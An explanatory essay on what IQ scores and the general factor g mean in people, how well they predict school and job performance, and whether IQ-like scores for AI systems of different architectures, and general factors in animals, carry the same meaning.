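# IQ-like scores and practical ability in AI systems of different architectures

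## What an IQ score measures in people

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a composite score from a set of mental tests, scaled so that the human average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. Schools, armies and employers have used such scores for more than a century. The scores are useful because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, and because the composite moderately predicts how people do at school and at work.

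Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now get similar scores. Some researchers give a chatbot an IQ test written for people, and others combine many AI benchmarks (standard sets of problems with known answers) into a single index. Either result is an IQ-like score, one number meant to sum up a system's general ability. It is an open question how much of IQ's meaning carries over to such a score. Everyone who takes an IQ test has a human brain, whereas AI systems differ from brains, and from one another, in architecture, the design of their computation. Most current chatbots are transformers, networks that relate each word of a text to the words around it. State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text so far, and small recursive networks pass their own output back through the same few layers many times.

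### From answers to a rank

An IQ test is a set of short subtests. The most common IQ test is the Wechsler scale for adults, whose fourth edition has 15 subtests. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* reports that the manual assigns them to four areas: verbal ability, perceptual organisation, working memory and processing speed. The test-taker repeats a string of digits in Digit Span, for example, and finds the piece that completes a pattern in Matrix Reasoning.

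An IQ score compares a person's raw score, the number of correct answers, with the scores of other people the same age. The publisher first gives the battery to a large sample chosen to represent the population in each age group, a step called norming. For each raw score, the publisher finds the share of the sample at that age that scored lower, then finds the point z on a standard normal curve with the same share below it. The IQ is 100 + 15z. A person who outscores half of their age group in the sample gets 100, one who outscores 84 percent gets 115, and one who outscores 98 percent gets about 130.

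An IQ score is a person's rank among other people, although its units look like an amount. Someone at 100 does not have twice the intelligence of someone at 50, and the step from 100 to 110 need not be the same gain in ability as the step from 130 to 140. The rank also depends on the population used for comparison. Raw scores rose by about three IQ points a decade through most of the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), so the same answers earn a lower IQ on newer norms. Only about one person in 30,000 scores at least four standard deviations above the mean (160 or higher), so a norming sample of a few thousand will usually contain nobody at that level. Psychologists treat reported scores far above 160 as dubious.

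IQ scores nearer the middle of the scale are fairly dependable. The standard error of a modern test can be as low as three points, and in one long-running study scores at 17 and 18 correlated at 0.86 with scores at ages five to seven. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Different test batteries agree less closely than these figures might suggest. In a group of twelve pupils who took three batteries, one scored 125, 110 and 105. These results concern reliability, which is the consistency of a test's scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, and claims about it are usually more modest. IQ tests are generally thought to measure the kind of intelligence that academic work requires, but to be a poor guide to creativity or social skill.

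### The positive manifold and the general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils' results in seemingly unrelated subjects were correlated. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even mathematics and the ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated at 0.45. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. In a Scottish sample that took 11 subtests of an earlier Wechsler battery, all 55 pairs correlated positively, from 0.14 (Digit Span with Object Assembly, a kind of jigsaw) to 0.72 (Vocabulary with Information, a test of general knowledge). The average was 0.42, compared with a typical figure of about 0.45 to 0.50 for human batteries. The tendency is strong but not universal. Archived results from hundreds of IQ tests, discussed in *g versus c*, often include some low,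 zero or negative correlations among items.

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that best summarises these correlations. A test's loading is how strongly the test is related to that factor, usually between 0 and 1. One common way to estimate g is to calculate the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the largest share of their variance. *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* points out that, given the positive manifold, every test must correlate positively with this sum. If the set of tests is broad, researchers often interpret the sum as g.

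How large a share should one expect? Suppose there are K tests, each rescaled to a variance of 1, and every pair correlates at r. The total variance is K. No test stands out from the rest, so the best weighted sum gives all of them equal weight, and its variance (with the squared weights adding up to 1) is 1 + (K − 1)r. The first principal component therefore takes this share of the whole:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

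Four tests that all correlate at 0.5 give (1 + 1.5) / 4, or 62.5 percent.

A bare percentage can mislead because it depends on the number of tests as well as how strongly they correlate. If the four tests were uncorrelated, r would be 0, but the first component would still account for 25 percent of the variance. With more tests, the share falls towards r. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 55 percent for ten tests and about 51 percent for forty. A factor model sets aside the variance unique to each test, so in this simplified example it gives 50 percent however many tests there are.

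Real data show the same gap. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) analysed four tests that volunteers aged 44 to 81 took on a touchscreen: completing patterns, matching symbols to digits against the clock, joining numbers and letters in alternating order, and solving a mix of verbal and number puzzles. One puzzle was to find the next number after 150, 137, 125, 114, 104, which is 95. The tests correlated at between 0.30 and 0.41, for which the formula predicts that the first component will account for 48 to 55 percent of the variance. It accounted for 55 percent. A factor model of the same scores gave 40 percent, which fell to 32 percent after a correction for age and sex, presumably because older people tended to do worse on all the tests. The share therefore depends on the method and on whether the analyst removes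 a background variable that affects every score, which matters when interpreting the usual summary that g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in people's mental test scores.

Because g summarises differences between individuals, it describes a population. A person can rank high or low on g relative to others, but it makes no sense to say that 45 percent of a person's thinking is g. Many small overlapping processes in the brain could produce the same correlations between test scores, so g need not have a single cause there.

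Mental tests have an average g loading of about 0.60, while Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, has a loading of around 0.80. Repeating digits backwards has a clearly higher loading than repeating them forwards, apparently because it requires more mental manipulation. A rote memory test can be as difficult as a reasoning test and still have a much lower loading. *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* recounts that Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who defended g for decades, compared the Wechsler subtests and found that those with higher loadings were better predictors of grades and class rank.

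In 1941 Raymond Cattell proposed splitting general ability, or g, into fluid ability, which is solving unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability, which is using acquired knowledge. One reason for separating them is that fluid ability tends to decline after early adulthood, while crystallised ability holds up much better. Cattell's student John Horn added further broad abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll reanalysed a large body of earlier data and arranged abilities in three levels. The merged Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has g at the top, about ten broad abilities under it (including fluid and crystallised), and some seventy narrow ones, such as spelling, at the bottom. Many current test batteries follow this scheme and report, alongside the total, separate scores for several broad abilities, which can differ considerably between two people with the same IQ.

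### What the score predicts

Predictive validity is the correlation between a test score and a later or outside result. IQ has high predictive validity for school. It correlates with grades and achievement scores at 0.60 to 0.70 in elementary school, 0.50 to 0.60 in high school, 0.40 to 0.50 in college and 0.30 to 0.40 in graduate school. Much of this decline comes from range restriction. Students with lower scores drop out, so those who remain differ less from each other, and the narrower spread of scores lowers the correlation even if ability matters as much as before. Range restriction is also central to a long dispute over how well IQ predicts job performance.

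*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reviews hundreds of studies from before the 1970s, which found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.3 between IQ test scores and job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that these figures were too low because supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance, are noisy, and because the studies covered only people who already had the job, after employers had filtered out many of the weaker candidates. They devised corrections for both problems, and in their 1998 summary they estimated the corrected correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51.

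The corrected correlation between test scores and job ratings depends heavily on how much narrower the spread of scores is among employees than among applicants. If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, dividing by the square root of 0.60 raises the correlation to 0.32. If the employer had also hired the better-scoring half of applicants on this same test, the spread of scores among those hired would be only 0.60 times the spread among applicants, and the standard formula for range restriction would raise 0.32 to about 0.49. If the spread had shrunk only to 0.90 times that among applicants, the same formula would give 0.35.

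Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that the field had been using the large correction where the small one belonged. Most validity studies test current employees, whom the employer chose by some other method, such as an interview. Choosing people by interview narrows the spread of ability scores only to the extent that interview results correlate with ability, and the highest correlations they found between different selection methods were around 0.50. At that level, the spread stays at 0.90 or more of its original size unless the employer hires fewer than one applicant in ten. The figures behind the large correction came from studies of applicants, where the narrowing can be severe, but analysts had applied them to every study. Without a sound estimate of the narrowing, Sackett and colleagues preferred not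 to correct for it, and their validity estimate for cognitive ability was 0.31.

The lower estimate of 0.31 has drawn serious objections. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, replied that employers select on ability even without an ability test, because they ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which correlate with it. People also drift towards jobs that suit their abilities, so ability varies less within any one occupation than in the population, whatever the hiring procedure. He added that the 0.51 was for jobs of medium complexity, whereas the 0.31 mixes jobs of every level, and ability matters more in complex work. Other critics pointed out that most of the older studies used a US Employment Service test battery whose manual reports the spread of scores in each sample, and that Hunter had based his corrections on those figures. Sackett's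 group found the amount of narrowing he derived from them implausible. The critics answered that measured spreads should count for more than an argument about what the spreads ought to be.

Newer data have lowered the estimate further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. This may be because the applicants have changed. In *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) examined 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that the variance explained had fallen from 42.3 percent in historical corrected figures to as little as 2.6 percent in contemporary ones. They attribute the drop to rising education, because applicants for jobs that require a degree have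 already been selected for ability before they are tested. The tests are still disputed, and Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) again defended their use in hiring and admissions in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that goes with the test score.

| Estimate for job performance | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|
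| Twentieth-century studies, large correction for range restriction | 0.51 | 26% |
| Twentieth-century studies, no correction for range restriction | 0.31 | 10% |
| Twenty-first-century studies, corrected | 0.22 | 5% |
| Twenty-first-century studies, as observed | 0.16 | 3% |

Squaring the correlations somewhat understates their practical value. At a correlation of 0.30, about 67 percent of people in the top fifth of test scores are above-average performers, compared with 33 percent of those in the bottom fifth, which is a useful difference for an employer who hires thousands. The two camps are also partly estimating different things. Among people who might realistically apply for the same job today, the correlation seems to be between 0.2 and 0.3. Across the whole range of human ability it is probably a good deal higher, but that is hard to observe because employers don't hire at random.

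How well general mental ability predicts performance also depends on how performance is measured. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found in 630 samples that ability predicted supervisors' ratings, production records, work samples, instructors' ratings and grades, but not equally well. The gap was especially wide in an earlier meta-analysis of salespeople (Vinchur et al., 1998), where general ability correlated at 0.40 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.04 with sales.

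### When two groups' scores are comparable

Comparing the scores of two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups. In a factor model, a person's expected score on a subtest is an intercept plus a loading times the person's ability. Weak invariance means that the two groups have equal loadings, and strong invariance means that their intercepts are equal too. A gap in average scores amounts to a gap in average ability only if strong invariance holds.

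Both the intercepts and the loadings can differ between groups. If a vocabulary test uses words that only one group met at school, people of equal ability from the two groups will get different scores, so the intercepts differ. If one group has memorised the word list, its scores depend on who studied the list and hardly at all on ability, so its loading drops sharply. Psychometricians also check individual questions for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have unequal chances of getting a question right.

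Cox and colleagues ran such checks on their four tests. A model with equal loadings and intercepts for men and women fitted about as well as one that let them differ, which supports strong invariance. They checked only for equal loadings between volunteers younger and older than about 63, since they expected the older group to score lower. Their statistical criteria gave slightly conflicting results, but the two sets of loadings were almost the same. Human brains differ in size and condition, and total brain volume correlated with g at 0.28 in the same study, but all human brains have the same basic design, so these comparisons are within a single architecture.

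### Three questions in one

Whether an AI system's IQ-like score "tracks" as IQ does in people is really three questions: whether AI abilities rise and fall together, whether a given score means the same for a machine as for a person, and whether the score predicts useful work. In people the three answers tend to agree, so one word can cover them all, but they are separate facts. The salespeople's ability scores were as good as anyone's but predicted almost nothing about their sales. Likewise, a collection of AI models might have a strong general factor even if the questions that are hard for them are quite different from the ones that are hard for people.

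Testing many AI systems on many tasks would show whether their abilities rise and fall together, as people's do. To match the human pattern, the correlations between tasks would have to be mostly positive, and a general factor would have to explain a share of the variance comparable to the 40 to 50 percent found in people, calculated by the same method. The factor's loadings would also have to be similar in transformers and in systems of other designs. AI systems would diverge from the human pattern if their abilities varied independently, if gains in one ability tended to come with losses in another, or if a general factor appeared among systems of one architecture but disappeared when others were added to the sample.

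An IQ score has the same meaning for a person and a machine only if, when their totals are equal, they have about the same chance of answering each question correctly, including the easy ones. If a machine scores 120 by solving problems that defeat most people who score 120, while failing others that most people who score 90 get right, it lacks the ability profile that a score of 120 indicates in people. The same is true if its score depends on contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in its training data, just as a person can score well on a vocabulary test by memorising the word list.

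IQ-like scores are judged here by how well they predict practical ability, meaning success at tasks people want done outside the test, such as software work, research or office work. Scores track practical ability if their correlation with it is within or above the human range of 0.2 to 0.5, and if systems of different architectures with equal scores do about equally good work. They diverge from it if the correlation is near zero or if systems with equal scores do very unequal work. The human range is a lenient standard for AI systems. Employees in one occupation have passed through years of selection, which narrows their spread of ability and lowers correlations. A sample of AI models can range from tiny networks to the largest in existence, and this wide spread raises correlations.

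## Why abilities might or might not rise together in machines

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. This matters for AI because each explanation traces the correlations to some human feature that a machine may lack. Charles Spearman thought that one underlying cause affects every test. Godfrey Thomson, his critic, thought that scores correlate because each test draws on many small mental processes, some of which other tests also use. More recent theories hold that abilities help each other grow, or that a few limits on attention hold people back on most tasks. All of these theories can reproduce the positive correlations in human scores, but they have different implications for a system with another architecture.

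### One cause, or many overlapping processes

In Spearman's model, a person's score on a test is the test's loading times the person's g, plus a part specific to that test. Two tests can correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, correlate at 0.48. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares g in this model to the temperature measured by a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree because the same heat drives them all. An economic index, by contrast, summarizes many figures without causing any of them. A good statistical fit can't show whether g is a cause, like temperature, or a summary, like the index.

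If g is a cause, nobody has established what it consists of. Researchers have proposed brain size, working memory and processing speed. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) mentions another proposal, the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Arthur Jensen called g a biologically based variable but said little more about it.

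Mitochondria can't explain a general factor among machines, so it would need another cause that varies from system to system and affects every task. The obvious candidate is the amount of computation and data used in training. If that is the cause, a general factor should appear among systems that share a design and differ in scale. It need not extend to other designs, where the same computation might add a lot of skill at one task and very little at another.

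Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations between test scores need no common cause. He supposed that the mind has a large number of elementary processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* adds that every bond in his model has the same chance of being sampled.

Suppose 1,000 processes vary independently from person to person, each with a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the processes that the test uses. If two tests each use 500 processes chosen independently at random, they will share about 250. Each score has a variance of 500, and the covariance (the variation that the two scores share) is about 250, so the correlation is about 250 / 500, or 0.5. Ten such tests would all correlate with one another at about 0.5, yet only about one process in a thousand would be used in all ten.

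If the tests draw on different fractions of the processes, p and q, the correlation is √(pq), which is again Spearman's formula, with √p and √q as the loadings. A typical mental test, with a g loading of 0.60, would draw on 36 percent of the processes, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, with a loading of 0.80, would draw on 64 percent. Correlations alone therefore can't show whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

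Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised other objections to Thomson. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they ought to use few processes. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, although the tasks are clearly related. Brain damage can destroy one specific ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt how robust these findings are. A more practical weakness is that Thomson never said what the bonds were, so nobody could count them.

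In Thomson's model, how closely a machine's abilities rise together depends on how many internal processes its tasks share. A robot assembled from separate programs for vision, speech and planning would have little overlap between tasks, and its makers could improve one program without changing the others. A network that sends every question through the same layers might have a great deal of overlap. But Thomson also assumed that the processes vary independently, which is doubtful for AI models, since a bigger training budget is likely to improve many processes at once. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 among eight AI benchmarks. Overlap alone could produce that figure only if a typical benchmark used about 82 percent of all the processes. A common cause such as training scale seems likelier to explain a good part of the correlation.

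### Abilities that help each other, and bottlenecks

Van der Maas and colleagues offer a different explanation, mutualism, which they adapted from models of ecosystems. Abilities start out separate but help each other develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations, for instance, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The growth of ability i follows the equation

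dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the ceiling it would reach by itself, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own ceiling plus whatever help it gets from the others.

If two abilities have uncorrelated, equally variable ceilings and each helps the other with strength c, their final correlation is 2c / (1 + c²), which is 0.47 when c is 0.25. With ten abilities that all help one another, a strength of 0.075 is enough for every pair to correlate at 0.5. Nothing in the model corresponds to g at the start of life, but when all the links are equal, it implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

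A single round of testing can't separate the two theories, so the useful evidence comes from following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than either a model in which g drives both abilities or investment theory, in which fluid ability helps build crystallised ability. The result covers only two abilities over a short period. Gilles Gignac objects that g seems to be stable from about age three, whereas under mutualism the correlations between abilities should grow through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan reply that Gignac's main premise is wrong.

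In machines, M corresponds to transfer during training, or how much practice at one skill, such as programming, changes performance at another, such as law. Researchers can test this directly by training a model on one skill and measuring others. The links may also be negative, because a network that learns a new task can lose some of its skill at an old one. At c = −0.25, the formula gives a correlation of −0.47, and abilities trade off against each other. Two programs that share no parts and no training have no links. Mutualism therefore allows a strong general factor, no general factor, or negatively correlated abilities, depending on how a system learns.

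Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway put forward in 2016, revises Thomson's idea by describing the kinds of processes that overlap. Some belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial tasks. Others are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, which people use in many kinds of test. No single process is necessary for every test, so in this theory g results from the correlations rather than causing them. Unlike Thomson's version, the theory explains why people have broad abilities that are less general than g, such as verbal ability. However, Conway and colleagues admit that it left the executive processes largely unspecified.

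The theory also treats these processes as a bottleneck. In its mathematical form, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of meeting its demands in each domain:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_D

A strength can make up for a weakness within one domain, but not across domains. If a puzzle needs both spatial and executive processes, and a person has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the spatial part and a 0.5 chance at the executive part, their chance of solving it is 0.45. Perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 0.5.

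Human bottlenecks need not be bottlenecks for a machine. People find it hard to repeat digits backwards, but a program that stores the whole string can reverse it easily, so the test might have almost no loading on a general factor among programs. A different limit, such as a poor ability to keep track of a long task, could affect many tests instead, and the tests that depend on it would then have the highest loadings. Process overlap theory therefore implies that machines could have a strong general factor with different loadings from the human one. If no limit affected most tasks, the theory would give little reason to expect a general factor.

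### The shared-architecture argument

People who take an IQ test share many abilities that the test doesn't check. Nearly all of them can see, remember last week, understand speech, handle objects and pursue a simple goal. They differ mainly in how well these abilities work. AI systems can lack some of them entirely. A text-only chatbot has no vision, a system may keep no memory from one session to the next, and a self-driving car can see but can't discuss a contract. Critics of the idea of an AI IQ conclude that the human general factor depends on a shared architecture and should weaken or disappear in a sample of very different machines.

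If adults took a football exam with a written part on the rules and a practical part on the pitch, their scores on the two parts would probably correlate, since people who play also learn the rules. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have done well on the written part but could not have taken the practical one. A trained monkey would have done well only on the practical part.

Pooling different kinds of AI systems can make two abilities correlate negatively, even if all the relevant abilities rise together within each kind. In a hypothetical sample with equal numbers of chatbots and driving systems, the chatbots average 60 on a law test, with a standard deviation of 10, and score 0 on a braking test. The driving systems average 60 on the braking test, with the same standard deviation, and score 0 on the law test. Across the whole sample, law and braking scores correlate at about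 −0.95.

The result depends on giving a system a zero when it can't take a test. Schools give blind pupils the exam in Braille instead of a zero. If the analyst leaves those scores blank, the correlation between law and braking can't be calculated, because no system has both scores. Whether a general factor appears can therefore depend on which systems are in the sample and how the analyst treats those that lack an input or an output.

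The blogger Scott Alexander defends the usefulness of "intelligence" for machines in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He compares intelligence to physical strength, a convenient word for abilities that usually go together. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother by any measure, but there may be no clear answer to whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger. Scores on the verbal and math parts of the SAT, a US college admission test, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, which correlate at 0.76. People still consider grip strength a meaningful concept even though that correlation is imperfect.

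Alexander bases his case for machines on what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Clever attempts to program human understanding into AI have tended to work less well than general learning methods with more computation and data. Larger networks with more training improve at a very wide range of tasks. For example, GPT-4 scores higher than its predecessor GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. Alexander expects such correlations between abilities to be useful but imperfect.

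Much of this dispute arises because the two sides compare different things. GPT-2 and GPT-4 are both transformers trained to predict text, so a general factor between them is not evidence about driving systems. The critics chose pairs of machines that have almost no tasks in common. Their examples are also out of date, because general-purpose models are now tested on video understanding and computer use as well as mathematics. Researchers can therefore look for a general factor across a wider range of tasks than they could in 2023.

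The critics also point out that AI abilities arrived in an unexpected order. Programs mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could write a fluent essay while failing to count the letters in a word. If machines had a general factor, they argue, researchers should be able to predict a model's other abilities from a few test results. Defenders reply that even IQ doesn't allow such precise predictions. If abilities are correlated, a model that does better at one task will probably do better at others, but the correlation doesn't show which task machines will master first. Many abilities did improve together when researchers enlarged their models to improve text prediction, which is the kind of pattern a general factor describes.

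Scaling laws are the best reason to expect abilities to correlate positively. They describe how a network's prediction error falls regularly as its size, training data and computation grow. Text covers programming, law, cooking and much else, so a model that predicts all of it better has probably improved in several of those areas. A sample of models with very different budgets should then show a positive manifold, meaning that all the abilities correlate positively. The reasoning is weaker for models with equal budgets, because scale no longer varies and a gain in one area may reflect attention the developer took away from another. A general factor that comes from scale could therefore be strong in a wide sample but weak among the few leading models a customer is choosing between.

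Others who accept a general factor place its cause at a lower level. The same kinds of neuron are found throughout the human brain, so a variation in how neurons function could affect every ability a little. In AI, the counterpart might be computing power or the efficiency of the underlying software. If so, a machine that combined several quite different learning systems would be less likely to show a general factor than one that used the same design throughout.

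### A deep world and a contingent one

Developers choose what to train their models on, which could make abilities correlate in machines for a reason that none of the human theories includes. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a post by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two ways AI models could come to do well on many benchmarks at once. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers can't improve one without improving the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and work on one does nothing for the others, but developers work on each because customers want models that do many things.

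Abilities have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same whether or not skills help one another. Suppose three developers each train a model in ten completely separate skills. One spends $1 million on each skill, another $2 million and the third $3 million. If score rises in proportion to spending, the third model scores highest on every skill and all ten skills correlate perfectly, even though no skill helped another. Some luck in each training run would lower the correlations to a more realistic level. The scores would then follow Spearman's equation, with the developer's budget in place of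 g.

Abilities can also rise together over time because newer models tend to get more training in everything. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that all the correlations stay positive after a linear time trend is removed. This suggests that time is not the whole explanation, but differences in developers' wealth and skill within any one year could still contribute.

Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for, and testing whether scores on it follow general capability. They should do so in a deep world but not in a contingent one. Such a skill is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure that a task is unfamiliar. Benchmarks that the best models fail probably also attract more attention than those they do well on, which would bias a collection of "unusual" tests.

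Developers invest heavily in specialised training material, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, which would make little sense if abilities improved together without it. Epoch AI treats this spending as stronger evidence for the contingent world than its own component analysis, in which Anthropic's Claude models stood out for computer-based tasks but not for advanced mathematics. The spending isn't conclusive, though, because practice in one industry might help in others. A more direct test would be to add training in a single skill and measure the others.

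In a deep world, a high IQ-like score gives an employer reason to expect good work even on a task nobody anticipated. The same score in a contingent world supports that expectation for whatever developers have paid to improve, so a firm with unusual needs should trust it less. Progress could still be broad in a contingent world, as long as developers kept funding every skill.

### Strange intelligence and tests for any mind

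The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, raise a more basic objection to ranking humans and machines on one scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no principled way to weight the countless goals and environments. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable formula might give it a very different score. They call intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles ours, and "strange" when it combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few people would make.

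Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image classifiers. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to see can make a classifier give it an absurd label. Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which people don't take as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ score. Puzzle-solving may go with a wider set of capacities in people, but it needn't in machines.

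The argument about weights is weaker if abilities correlate strongly. Suppose two researchers each build an index from five tests, with no test in common, and every test correlates with every other at r. Their indexes will correlate at 5r / (1 + 4r). If r is 0.45, roughly the human figure, the indexes correlate at 0.80. If r is 0.82, they correlate at 0.96, and the choice of tests would hardly change the ranking. If r is 0.185, they correlate at only 0.53, and many systems would change places. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also tie the loss of information to weak correlations between dimensions. For people, they rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold.

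Their warning about IQ tests still holds despite this reply. Even if machines' scores on one set of tasks were perfectly correlated, that would not show that a puzzle test predicts performance on tasks outside that set, or that the machines solve the puzzles the way humans do.

In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged IBM's Watson, which had just beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to take an IQ test. He and his colleagues would compile a special battery of intelligence tests and calculate the computer's IQ. The computer scientists David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo answered that IQ tests were not suitable for machines. Such tests leave out abilities that nearly everyone has, because a question that everybody gets right doesn't help to rank people, but these may be the abilities most in doubt for a machine.

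Hernández-Orallo and Dowe instead proposed universal psychometrics, which would measure humans, other animals and machines with methods that don't assume the test-taker is human. One approach places an agent in simple artificial environments and rewards it for good actions. The environments are generated from a mathematical definition of complexity to keep human culture from influencing the choice. In an early trial in 2011, people and Q-learning, a simple program that learns from rewards by trial and error, took such a test and scored about the same. Evidently, a test can be free of human bias and still miss most of what makes people more capable than a simple program.

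*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* identifies two further problems with applying human methods to machines. The g factor describes a population, so it doesn't measure how general any one agent is. Ability estimates from item response theory, a family of models that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together, also depend on the population that supplied the answers. Scores from a human sample and a chatbot sample are therefore not directly comparable, even if both took the same test.

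That work proposes measuring an agent's capability and generality separately, using the difficulty of the tasks it solves. For example, one agent might solve every task up to difficulty 5 and none above, while another solves half the tasks at each level up to 10. If each level has the same number of tasks, both agents get the same total. The first is more general because it has no gaps below its limit. A single IQ-like score would rate the two equally, although only the first would be dependable on easy work. The method still needs a measure of difficulty that suits both humans and machines.

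### General factors in other animals

Animals let researchers look for a general factor in brains that differ from ours. The most evidence comes from mice. A standard battery has five tasks, such as learning a maze, telling smells apart and remembering which sound or place came before a shock. The first component usually explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance, which sounds close to the human figure. Researchers have also reported general factors in monkeys, chimpanzees, dogs and some birds. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) reported one for pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

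The correlations behind these percentages are weak. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled 555 correlations and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. That average is less than half the typical human figure of 0.45. But the animal test batteries are small, which raises the first component's share of the variance. Five tests that correlate at 0.185 give it 35 percent, in the middle of the range for mice, while five that correlate at 0.45 would give it 56 percent. Many animal studies also tested only a few dozen subjects, so chance correlations can raise the share further.

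In some animals, abilities barely rise together. *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* reports correlations from −0.17 to 0.24 among four traits in pheasants. The first component explained 35 percent of the variation, compared with 25 percent if the traits were unrelated, and one kind of learning loaded on it in the opposite direction from the other three traits. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further evidence ties it to general intelligence.

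Studies of chimpanzees show that finding a general factor can depend heavily on the set of tasks and the method of analysis. In a 2010 study, Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children. They found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either group. Hopkins and colleagues later gave 13 similar tasks to 99 chimpanzees, analysed the scores without sorting the tasks into categories beforehand, and found a general factor. Since the earlier study missed a general factor even in human children, we can infer little about chimpanzee brains from its failure to find one in chimpanzees.

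Comparisons between species give larger figures. Across 62 primate species, one factor accounted for 65 percent of the variance in innovation, tool use, social learning, difficult foraging and deception, and it correlated with brain size. The species ranged from lemurs and their relatives to great apes, and such a wide range raises the correlations. The data were also counts of published reports, which may partly reflect how closely scientists have watched each species. Researchers found no general factor when they analysed the results of 17 experimental tasks with 99 individual primates from seven species.

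The link with brain size is consistent with a single cause related to scale, at least among animals whose brains share a basic plan. Thomson's model can fit the weak correlations within species if animals rely more than people do on specialised processes, such as the spatial memory of birds that hide food. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, warn against inferring either explanation from the statistics, since a general factor is a pattern in scores and need not be an evolved trait.

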